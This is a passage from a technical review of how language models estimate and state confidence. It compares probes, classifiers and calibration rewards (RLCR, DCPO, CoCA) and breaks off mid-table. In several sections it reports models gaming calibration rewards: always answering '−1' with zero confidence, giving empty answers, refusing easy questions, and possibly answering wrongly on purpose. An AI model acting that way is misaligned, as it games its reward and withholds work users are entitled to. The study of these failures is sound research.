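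At the 95% target, wrong answers that passed the probe's gate made up about 3% of all answers. People would check the 38% of answers that did not pass. Of those, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

Alves and Vermeersch conclude that the hidden states carry more information about correctness than Gemma can express. But the probe learned from about 75,000 labelled examples, while Gemma judged its answers without any training for the task. The text classifier, which had the labels but not the hidden states, recovered about half of the probe's AUROC advantage over Gemma as judge. The other half may come from the hidden states, though a stronger text classifier might recover some of that too.

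The six new datasets also consisted of questions about given passages, but Gemma answered only 65% correctly, compared with 81% on the original datasets. The probe still ranked answers better than any other score, but its threshold did not transfer. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 were 95% accurate on the original datasets and 88% on the new ones. Even with a threshold chosen on the new data, the gate accepted only a third as many answers as it had on the original datasets.

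The evidence is also thin for questions that a model must answer from memory. On the 164 TruthfulQA test questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and Gemma as judge had 0.66, a difference well within the margin of error. A more accurate model would make fewer errors for the probe to learn from, which was also a difficulty for ConfidNet.

### Three comparisons with joint training

Three studies of reinforcement learning have used frozen estimators as baselines. Each trained a language model for correctness alone, attached an estimator to it, and compared the result with a model trained for both correctness and confidence. The baselines were very different:

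| Study | Estimator | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | linear probe | final-layer hidden state after the solution |
| Damani and colleagues | language model with 7 billion parameters | text of the question and solution |
| Ma and colleagues | three-layer network | log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | two-layer network | hidden states for the question |
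| Li and colleagues | language model with 1.5 billion parameters | text of the question |

The last two rows come from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence together, with the strongest baseline, a classifier as large as the model it judged. The mathematics results are averages over three datasets. "Warm-up" means the model first trained on 500 written analyses of what might be wrong with a solution.

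| Method | HotpotQA, AUROC | HotpotQA, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Mathematics, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR with warm-up | not tested | not tested | 0.78 | 0.08 |

RLCR did slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA. On mathematics, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than plain RLCR did, and it tied with the warm-up version. The frozen model's own token probabilities, which need no second model, had the best AUROC on HotpotQA. Their ECE was poor, but Platt scaling could probably have fixed that without changing the AUROC, as it did for Alves and Vermeersch.

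None of the estimators was very informative on HotpotQA. The frozen model was right 63% of the time, so reporting 0.63 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.233. The probe scored 0.24, the classifier 0.22 and RLCR 0.21.

RLCR had a larger advantage on unfamiliar tasks. After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues tested the methods on six other datasets, including mathematics, science and trivia questions. RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier and 0.53 for the probe. Its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for the classifier and 0.38 for the probe.

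Part of RLCR's advantage comes from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Its HotpotQA responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness alone. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets, slightly worse than the classifier on both. The classifier needs a second large model, but RLCR also adds computation to every answer.

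A classifier's size affects what it can detect in a solution. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on HotpotQA, using either ordinary solutions or RLCR responses with the stated confidence removed. The classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when their input included RLCR's analysis. The 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either input, which suggests that it could detect the signs of a doubtful solution without the analysis.

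Ma and colleagues report a much wider gap between a post-hoc classifier and their own method, DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.642 and DCPO had 0.914. But the classifier was a weak baseline, as the frozen model's probability for its whole response had an AUROC of 0.736 with no training. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the classifier scored 0.575 and the response probability scored 0.749.

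The classifier's training target may have contributed to this. Ma and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question and trained the classifier to predict their average accuracy. Right and wrong responses to the same question therefore had the same target, so training did not teach the classifier to tell them apart. However, a version of DCPO that also used only average accuracy as its target had an AUROC of 0.852 on AIME24. The classifier's narrow input, a list of token log-probabilities, is a more likely cause. On two of three programming benchmarks, the classifier again did slightly worse than the response probability.

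Li and colleagues tested estimators that report confidence before the model answers, which lets a system pass a hard question to another model without waiting for a bad answer. Their own method, CoCA, trains a language model to write its confidence before its answer, with separate rewards for the two. They trained all the methods only on mathematics. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, with AUROC before the slash and ECE after it.

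| Test questions | Probe | Separate classifier | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.24 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
| Programming | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.16 |
| Factual | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.26 |

The probe's average AUROC on mathematics is much higher than CoCA's only because of AIME25, a 30-problem benchmark that counts equally with three others. The model with the probe solved three of the problems and CoCA solved one, so the AUROC there depends on the confidence given to a few questions. It was 1.00 for the probe and 0.40 for CoCA. Without AIME25, the averages would be 0.79 for the probe and 0.82 for CoCA.

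The probe's failure on programming is more convincing. The model got 77% of these questions right, so an ECE of 0.71 means the probe's average confidence was only about 0.06. The probe was trained only on mathematics questions, and it gave nearly every programming task a very low confidence. On factual questions, however, it was better calibrated than CoCA.

Results for smaller models also varied. With 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's ECE was 0.10 on mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.46 on factual questions, while CoCA's was 0.09 on all three. CoCA's joint training did not guarantee good calibration on new tasks either. With 3 billion parameters, its ECE on programming was 0.28, compared with 0.37 for the probe.

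### Stale labels

Li and colleagues argue that confidence depends on the current policy, so labels collected once go out of date as the model learns. Suppose a probe is calibrated for a model that gets half its answers right, and further training raises the model's accuracy to 70%. If the probe's average confidence is still 0.5, its expected calibration error is at least 0.2. Further training also changes the hidden states, so the probe's weights may no longer suit them.

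Stale labels are a problem for a model that continues to train, but they do not explain the results above, because the policy stayed the same in each study. Damani and colleagues labelled answers from the same finished model whose answers their probe and classifier later scored. Ma and colleagues took their labels from the checkpoint they evaluated, and Li and colleagues attached their estimators to a model that had already finished training for accuracy. The estimators did worst when the kind of question changed.

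Fresh labels also helped little in a related experiment by Damani and colleagues. They took the model trained on correctness and continued reinforcement learning only on its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence, grading new responses as the model produced them. On HotpotQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.08, close to the linear probe's 0.55 and 0.10. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point because its responses have become less varied.

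When labels do become outdated, the remedy is to collect new ones and refit the estimator. Alves and Vermeersch could do this with little compute. They generated answers to nearly 99,000 questions and extracted the hidden states in six hours on one graphics processor, then fitted the probe in less than two minutes. Refitting a classifier with 7 billion parameters after every update would take far more compute.

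### Question difficulty

Another explanation from Li and colleagues is that frozen labels teach an estimator superficial patterns, such as how hard a question looks, instead of the model's own uncertainty. Consistent with this, a separate classifier that saw only the question text had an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics, almost the same as the 0.84 of the probe on the larger model's hidden states. The hidden states apparently added little to what another model could tell from the question. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that many language models can estimate the uncertainty of other models as well as their own.

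An estimator that reads only the question has no access to the model's answer, so the best it can do is report the model's chance of success on that question. CoCA has the same target, the share of sampled answers that are right, and learned it better on programming questions. Li and colleagues did not separate the effect of frozen labels from other differences, such as CoCA's ability to adjust the whole language model.

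Difficulty for people in general also differs from difficulty for one model. Kadavath and colleagues point out that different models can answer different questions correctly. Researchers could test which kind of difficulty an estimator has learned by comparing two models on questions that only one of them gets right. An estimator that has learned general difficulty would give both models about the same confidence on these questions, while one that tracks a particular model's knowledge would give higher confidence to the model that answers correctly.

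### Distorted features

Ma and colleagues give a third explanation, that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representation so badly that no post-hoc method can do much about miscalibration. They infer this from their classifier's low AUROC. Their experiment does not test the explanation, because the classifier's only input was token log-probabilities, not the internal representation. The classifier also did worse than a simple product of token probabilities.

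Those probabilities became somewhat less informative during training. The average AUROC of the response probability across the five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.796 before reinforcement learning to 0.749 after it. However, the model also gave different answers after training, so some errors may have become harder to detect.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.65 and the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, although both had access to the same question and solution. The gap could be a sign that reinforcement learning distorted the model's features, since the probe used features from the model after reinforcement learning, while the classifier started from the original pretrained model. But the gap could also arise because the classifier could adjust 7 billion weights, while the probe could only take a weighted sum of features from the last layer.

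The last layer may also be a poor place for a probe. Chen and colleagues found that the parts of a model most sensitive to the correctness of a reasoning step are concentrated in its middle layers. A probe there might have done better than one on the last layer, even if reinforcement learning had left the features intact.

To test for distortion, researchers could run the same questions and answers through models saved before and after reinforcement learning, fit identical probes to each model's hidden states at several layers, and compare AUROC on new questions. If the later model's probes had lower AUROC at every layer, this would support Ma and colleagues' explanation. If a fully fine-tuned classifier did equally well starting from either model, the useful information would still be recoverable, and a stronger post-hoc estimator could solve the problem without changing the answers.

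## One reward for the answer and the stated confidence: RLCR

A probe or a separate classifier leaves the language model's answers alone. Damani and colleagues took the opposite approach with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which trains one model both to answer and to state its confidence. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer, and the whole response earns

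reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score with λ = 1. At confidence 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

### How the confidence score reaches the answer

Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group contains four responses:

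| Response | Reward under RLCR | Advantage under RLCR | Advantage, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| right, confidence 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| wrong, confidence 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.50 |

The right answer with confidence 0.1 gets a fifth of the reinforcement it would get if only correctness counted. In general, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong answer with the same confidence q, rather than the 1 more it earns under a correctness reward. RLCR therefore rewards being right more strongly than a correctness reward does when confidence is above 0.5, and more weakly when it is below.

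The confidence part of the reward has two separate effects on the model. Let x be the question, a the reasoning and answer, and c the analysis and stated confidence that follow. The policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution over token sequences, and it writes the two parts in order:

π(a, c | x) = π(a | x) × π(c | x, a)

If s = −(q − correctness)² is the confidence part of the reward, the gradient of its expected value is

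E[s × ∇ log π(a | x)] + E[s × ∇ log π(c | x, a)]

Each ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make those tokens more likely. The term with c trains the confidence for an answer the model has already written, much as a probe's loss does. The term with a makes an answer more likely if its confidence scored well, which gives the model an incentive to become predictable. The expected Brier score includes p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right, and this term is small whether the answer is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong.

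A stop-gradient has no obvious place here. Putting one on the target would change nothing, because a 0-or-1 target passes no useful gradient. The model also has no confidence head to detach from the backbone, since the same layers produce the answer and the confidence. Developers could stop the confidence tokens from sending gradient into the hidden states of the answer tokens, but this would not change the term with a, where the score only multiplies the gradient of the answer's own probability. To remove that term, developers have to withhold the confidence reward from the answer tokens, as DCPO and CoCA do.

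### Why accuracy still pays

RLCR keeps the term containing a and relies on the correctness reward to outweigh the incentive to give answers that are certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that it does in their Theorem 1, which has two parts. First, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the chance p that the answer is right. Second, when q equals p for every answer, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

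The proof covers a wider family of rewards:

reward = w × correctness − S(q, correctness)

Here w is the weight on correctness, so a larger w does the same job as a smaller λ. S is a scoring rule, with S(q, 1) the penalty for a right answer at confidence q and S(q, 0) the penalty for a wrong one. The expected reward is

wp − [p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0)]

Only the bracket depends on q, and for a proper scoring rule it is smallest at q = p, so the reward gives the model an incentive to state its confidence honestly.

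For the incentive to be right, set q = p and call the result W(p). More accurate answers never earn less if W never falls as p rises, so the proof looks at its slope:

W′(p) = w − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)] − [p S′(p, 1) + (1 − p) S′(p, 0)]

The last bracket is the rate at which the expected penalty would change if the model shaded its report slightly while its chance of being right stayed the same. It is zero, because p is already the best report. This leaves

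W′(p) = w − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

Higher accuracy therefore never lowers the reward if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ w for every p. (The last line of the published derivation drops w and a minus sign, but this condition is correct.)

The left side of this condition is the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong after stating confidence p. When p is low, the scoring rule penalizes a right answer more than a wrong one, so the correctness reward must be at least as large as this extra penalty. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a weight of w = 1 is just enough, and W(p) is then p². Any other proper scoring rule with a bounded extra penalty also works once w is large enough.

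The theorem identifies the best behaviour, but training may not reach it. The proof assumes that the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being correct, which is not true at the start of training. If the model states confidence q for an answer with chance p of being correct, the expected reward is q(2p − q). This is zero at q = 0 for any p, so a model that states 0 on hard problems gets no reward for solving them until its confidence rises. Raising the confidence can increase the expected reward, but only by at most 0.0025 when p = 0.05. The theorem also applies to each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them, so it does not rule out interference between the two goals.

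### Where the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also proper, with a penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The extra penalty for a surprising right answer is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite w is always large enough to offset it. The table compares the expected reward under the two scores with equal weights (w = 1) and honest confidence.

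| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, gets a higher reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The reward falls as p rises from 0 to 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and then increases. A larger w makes the problem smaller, but even at w = 3 the wrong answer gets a higher reward than any answer with less than about a 13% chance of being right.

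Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. A hidden process picks one of five options, each with its own probability, and the model sees between zero and five past picks before guessing the next one. The model may also answer −1, which is always wrong, and state a confidence of 0. Trained with the Brier score, the model guessed right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. Trained with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy.

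The same reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues believe that collapse depends on the data and model size. The shape of the reward suggests, more specifically, that starting accuracy matters. A small gain in accuracy raises the reward once accuracy is above 27%, and the untrained model already got 39.7% of HotpotQA questions right. On the artificial task, a guess made without seeing past picks is right only 20% of the time on average. The instructions also told the model that it could answer −1, so it did not have to discover that option by chance.

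### Rewards for calibration alone

If the reward contains no correctness term, w is 0, and even the Brier score fails the condition for any p below one half. Two earlier methods come close to this case. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, had a language model summarise where the chains disagreed, and fine-tuned on the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to calibrate the stated confidence, and report a lower calibration error with no loss of task performance. Damani and colleagues class this reward as a Brier score that optimises calibration alone, but Xu and colleagues say it encourages accurate, high-confidence predictions, which a Brier score by itself does not favour.

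*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score with no reward for correctness. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability and clips slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite. Clipping limits the penalty for a correct answer given with low confidence. If the limits were 0.01 and 0.99, for example, a correctness weight of 4.6 would satisfy the theorem's condition. But the paper uses a weight of 0, so clipping does not protect accuracy.

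Bani-Harouni and colleagues protect the answer by treating its tokens as part of the input during training, like the question. The model writes its confidence in a separate step after the answer, and only the confidence tokens receive the reward. This removes the term with a from the policy gradient and keeps the term with c. The table shows accuracy and ECE on TriviaQA before and after this training.

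| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.1% | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 65.0% | 0.277 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.9% | 41.9% | 0.533 | 0.148 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52.4% | 52.8% | 0.362 | 0.130 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 0.321 | 0.092 |

Accuracy can still change, because confidence training adjusts weights that the model also uses to answer. Here it changed by less than two points in either direction, with no general decline. The trained confidence also carried over to new questions better than a probe did. On MedQA's medical exam questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.66 for the model trained on TriviaQA and 0.55 for a probe trained on the same dataset.

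Damani and colleagues warn that methods like these two can harm accuracy, particularly in larger models, which might deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* gave the answer tokens no credit for the confidence score, so the warning does not apply to its experiments. It does apply to Damani and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model, which gave empty or trivial answers after they applied a Brier score alone to the whole response. When they applied the same score only to the analysis and confidence, accuracy was 62.0%, close to the starting model's 63.0%.

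Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse in another model of that size. They trained it for accuracy, then continued with a confidence reward alone. Its responses became much shorter, and it began to refuse easy questions. Asked for the value of x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and then asked for more context. In their format the confidence comes before the answer, so the model can avoid a Brier penalty even on easy questions by stating zero confidence and then refusing to answer.

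The behaviour is real, but the warning's claim about larger models remains a conjecture. Neither experiment compared models of different sizes, and Tan and colleagues had already seen a 3-billion-parameter model answer "Unknown" with confidence 0 when the Brier score had too much weight. These cases also don't show a model working out the right answer and then hiding it, since a model can refuse or give an empty answer without knowing the right one.

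### Accuracy in the original experiments

In the original experiments, RLCR greatly improved calibration and left accuracy almost unchanged. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone (RLVR), using test questions of the same kind as the training questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
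| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The margin of error for Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA is about three points, so none of these differences means much by itself. But all four go in the same direction, and they are consistent with a real loss of up to a point of accuracy. The gain in calibration comes mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, without the new reward, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

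Results on unfamiliar tasks were less consistent. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR averaged 56.2% accuracy on six other datasets, compared with 53.9% for RLVR. After training on mathematics, it averaged 50.9% on five other datasets, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. The clearest loss was on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, where the model trained on mathematics scored 12.0% with RLCR and 15.2% with RLVR, with margins of error of only about one point. On TriviaQA, the same RLCR model scored higher than its RLVR counterpart, 61.0% to 58.3%.

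### Reruns that found a cost

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems and found a larger loss. They tested the model trained on correctness alone both with and without asking it to state its confidence after the answer.

| Benchmark | Correctness only, no confidence asked | Correctness only, confidence asked | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
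| AIME25 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| AMC23 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC24 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

Ma and colleagues highlight the drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24. They ran its 30 problems four times, so the gap is about nine attempts out of 120. On three of the five benchmarks, RLCR did better than the model asked for a confidence, and its average was only 0.9 points lower. The higher baseline loses much of its lead over RLCR once it also has to state a confidence.

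Their other runs make chance a less likely explanation. RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training on all five benchmarks for both Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The most convincing case is Llama3.1-8B on the 500 problems of MATH-500, where accuracy was 36.3% with correctness-only training and 28.8% with RLCR. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, RLCR lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 32.0% to 26.7% in one version and from 27.8% to 24.8% in another. Having to write a confidence cannot explain the whole drop, because DCPO's models also write one and roughly matched the accuracy of correctness-only training.

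Li and colleagues reran RLCR, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, and compared it with their own method, CoCA. They report accuracy of 49.0% for RLCR and 49.9% for CoCA on mathematics, 74.5% and 77.5% on programming, and 25.2% and 29.0% on factual questions. The table has no model trained on correctness alone, so it does not directly measure any accuracy lost by using RLCR. On SimpleQA, they measured accuracy of 3.3% before any training, 3.7% for CoCA and 0.65% for RLCR, which resembles the loss that Damani and colleagues saw on the same benchmark.

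### Possible reasons for the clash

The choice of model does not explain the disagreement, since Qwen3-8B lost less than a point on HotpotQA in one study and several points on mathematics and programming in the other. The difficulty of the problems may explain it better. On a problem the model rarely solves, well-calibrated confidence is low, and RLCR gives little extra reward for a right answer. This fits the losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench and the small loss on easier programming problems, from 94.4% to 93.1%. It fits the MATH-500 result for Qwen3-14B less well, because that model lost 2.4 points even though correctness training had brought it to 95.0%.

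The number of responses in a group may matter too. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, and Ma and colleagues sampled 8. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance that a group contains no right answer is 43% with 8 responses and 3% with 32. Under a correctness reward, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Under RLCR, the wrong responses with the lowest confidence still get positive advantages, so training reinforces their answers along with their confidence.

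How much this matters depends on whether each advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Standard GRPO does this, but Damani and colleagues left it out. Suppose every response in a group is wrong, half with confidence 0.1 and half with 0.2. The rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, so the advantages are only 0.015 and −0.015. The division turns them into 1 and −1, so a negligible preference for wrong answers that the model already doubts becomes as strong a training signal as a correctness reward gives when half the group is right. Theorem 1 would also no longer describe what training optimises, because it concerns the undivided reward. Both Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues define GRPO with the division. If they kept it when they ran RLCR, it could explain part of the loss.

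One experiment by Li and colleagues counts against any simple version of this account. Using their own format, which puts confidence before the answer, they compared a combined reward for accuracy and confidence, applied to the whole response, with separate rewards for the two parts. The combined reward did not lower accuracy on mathematics, which was 52.8% compared with 49.9% for separate rewards, a gap due mostly to three more problems solved on AIME25. But confidence stated before the answer cannot reflect flaws in a particular answer, so the credit that reaches the answer tokens is closer to random noise than to a preference for doubtful answers.

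Length limits could also play a part. Ma and colleagues capped responses at 3,000 tokens, while Damani and colleagues allowed 4,096 for mathematics. A long attempt at a competition problem may reach the limit before the model states its confidence. However, DCPO ran under the same cap without a similar loss, so the cap would have to interact with the shared reward to explain the difference.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running RLCR on the same competition problems with and without the division, and with groups of 8 and 32. They could then look at problems that the correctness-trained model sometimes solves. If the RLCR model often answered these wrongly with confidence near 0, the incentive to become predictable would be the likely cause. If its additional errors had middling or high confidence, interference between the two goals would be more plausible.

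## Separate rewards for answer tokens and confidence tokens: DCPO and CoCA

RLCR gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a good confidence score also reinforces the answer that came with it. DCPO and CoCA score the answer and the confidence separately and use each score to train only the corresponding tokens. The model states its confidence after the answer in DCPO and before it in CoCA.

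### Two advantages for each response

In DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence q. Ma and colleagues give the reasoning and answer a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence earns

confidence reward = −|q − target|

target = h × group success rate + (1 − h) × correctness

The group success rate is the share of correct answers among the responses sampled for the same question. Correctness is 1 if the individual response is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the main experiments, h is 0.5.

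DCPO turns each reward into its own advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then uses masking to apply the answer's advantage only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence's advantage only to the confidence tokens. The table shows the result for the four responses from the RLCR example. Half of them are right, so the target is 0.75 for a right answer and 0.25 for a wrong one.

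| Response | Confidence reward | Advantage, answer tokens | Advantage, confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, confidence 0.9 | −0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| right, confidence 0.1 | −0.65 | 1 | −1 |
| wrong, confidence 0.1 | −0.15 | −1 | 1 |
| wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.65 | −1 | −1 |

RLCR reinforces the right answer with confidence 0.1 only a ninth as much as the right answer with confidence 0.9. DCPO reinforces both answers equally and discourages only the stated confidence of 0.1.

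Masking needs a clear boundary between the answer tokens and the confidence tokens in a response. Ma and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward when the model breaks the format, which happened in 1.6% of responses at the start of training and about 0.2% after 40 steps.

CoCA (co-optimized confidence and answers) also uses two masked advantages. Its confidence reward is −(q − group success rate)², which does not depend on whether the particular answer is right. In tests by Li and colleagues on mathematics, the confidence q was available after about 10 tokens, compared with about 840 for RLCR.

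### Which target suits which position

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right target for a confidence estimate depends on what the model has already written. Before the model answers, it can only estimate its chance of solving the question, which the group success rate measures. After it answers, it can also judge the particular answer, so the target should be that answer's correctness. CoCA follows this rule, but DCPO mixes the two targets.

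Ma and colleagues include the group success rate because it is less noisy than the right-or-wrong result of a single answer. The average over G independent responses has 1/G of the variance. They tried several values of h, and the table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| h | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correctness only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
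| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group success rate only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The ECE column mostly supports Finlay and colleagues, since relying on the group success rate alone made calibration much worse. More surprisingly, accuracy varied by more than two points, even though h affects only the reward for the confidence tokens. Some of this variation may be chance, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but confidence training can also change the answers even when its reward isn't applied to the answer tokens.

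### Leakage through shared weights

Masking removes the answer-token term from the gradient of the confidence score, so an answer no longer becomes more likely because its confidence scored well. This removes the model's direct incentive to become predictable, as a stop-gradient on the target would. Masking doesn't act as a stop-gradient on the features, because the same weights produce both answer and confidence tokens.

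Let g_a be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, and g_c the gradient of the log-probability of the confidence that follows. If training takes a small step of size ε along g_c, the log-probability of the answer changes by about

ε × (g_a · g_c)

The answer is unaffected only if this inner product is zero.

A model with two weights shows how confidence training can change accuracy. Let the log-odds of a right answer be w₁ + 0.5w₂, and let the log-odds of writing "0.9" instead of "0.1" be w₂. Both weights start at 0, so the model is right half the time and writes "0.9" half the time. The gradients of the two log-odds are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their inner product is 0.5. Suppose confidence training lowers w₂ by 1. The model now writes "0.9" only 27% of the time, as intended, but its chance of being right also falls from 50% to 38%. If the coefficient of w₂ in the first log-odds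 were −0.5, this chance would rise to 62%.

This leakage is a form of interference. It can make a right answer more or less likely, depending on how the weights are shared, but the confidence reward does not favour either change. If the accuracy reward stays on during training, it can reverse a loss of accuracy. In the example, raising w₁ by 0.5 brings the chance of a right answer back to 50% without changing the confidence.

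*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for leakage. It uses the same kind of masking for models that answer first, then analyse their uncertainty and state a confidence. It compares two ways of computing the advantage for the analysis and confidence tokens. One subtracts the average confidence reward of the whole group. The other subtracts the average among responses with the same outcome, so the confidence in a right answer is compared only with the confidence in other right answers. The answer tokens got the same kind of advantage in both cases. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

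| Test | Masked, whole-group average | Masked, same-outcome average | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.8% | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| AIME 2023–25 | 8.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

The worse average lowered scores by one to two points on all three tests, although the choice of average directly affected only tokens written after the answer. If these differences are not due to chance, they must have come through the shared weights. Masking did not improve accuracy over RLCR here, even with the better average.

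Leakage can also improve accuracy. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an analysis of its confidence after the answer, and rewarded the analysis separately. When they withheld this reward, accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.3% to 69.6%. This result comes from a single run. The confidence also affects how strongly their method reinforces each answer, so shared weights may not be the only cause.

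How much leaks probably depends on how much weight the confidence tokens get. DCPO divides the sum over all tokens by the response length, which averages about 1,300 tokens, and only a few of those are confidence tokens. Pavlenko and colleagues average over each part separately, so the analysis and confidence count as much as the whole solution.

### An answer conditioned on a number

With CoCA, confidence training has another way to change the answers. The model writes the number first, and the answer is conditioned on everything before it:

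π(c, a | x) = π(c | x) × π(a | x, c)

where x is the question, c the confidence and a the answer. Changing how often the model writes each number can therefore change its accuracy, even if π(a | x, c) stays the same.

Suppose a model writes "0.9" half the time and "0.4" half the time, and solves the question 60% of the time after "0.9" but only 40% of the time after "0.4". Its overall success rate is 50%. Training favors the confidence value closer to that rate, so "0.4" becomes more common. If the model ends up always writing "0.4", its success rate falls to 40%, which exactly matches its stated confidence.

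Masking contributes to this problem because the confidence number affects the answer, but the accuracy reward isn't applied to the number's tokens. One combined reward would reward the model for writing whichever number leads to better answers. CoCA can still avoid the loss if the accuracy reward teaches the model to answer equally well after either number.

Li and colleagues' results show that asking a model to state its confidence before answering can change accuracy a lot, even without a confidence reward. The table compares models trained for correctness alone, the same kind of model also prompted to state a confidence, and CoCA. All were trained only on mathematics.

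| Model size and questions | Correctness only | Correctness only, confidence asked | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 39.4% | 30.9% | 36.9% |
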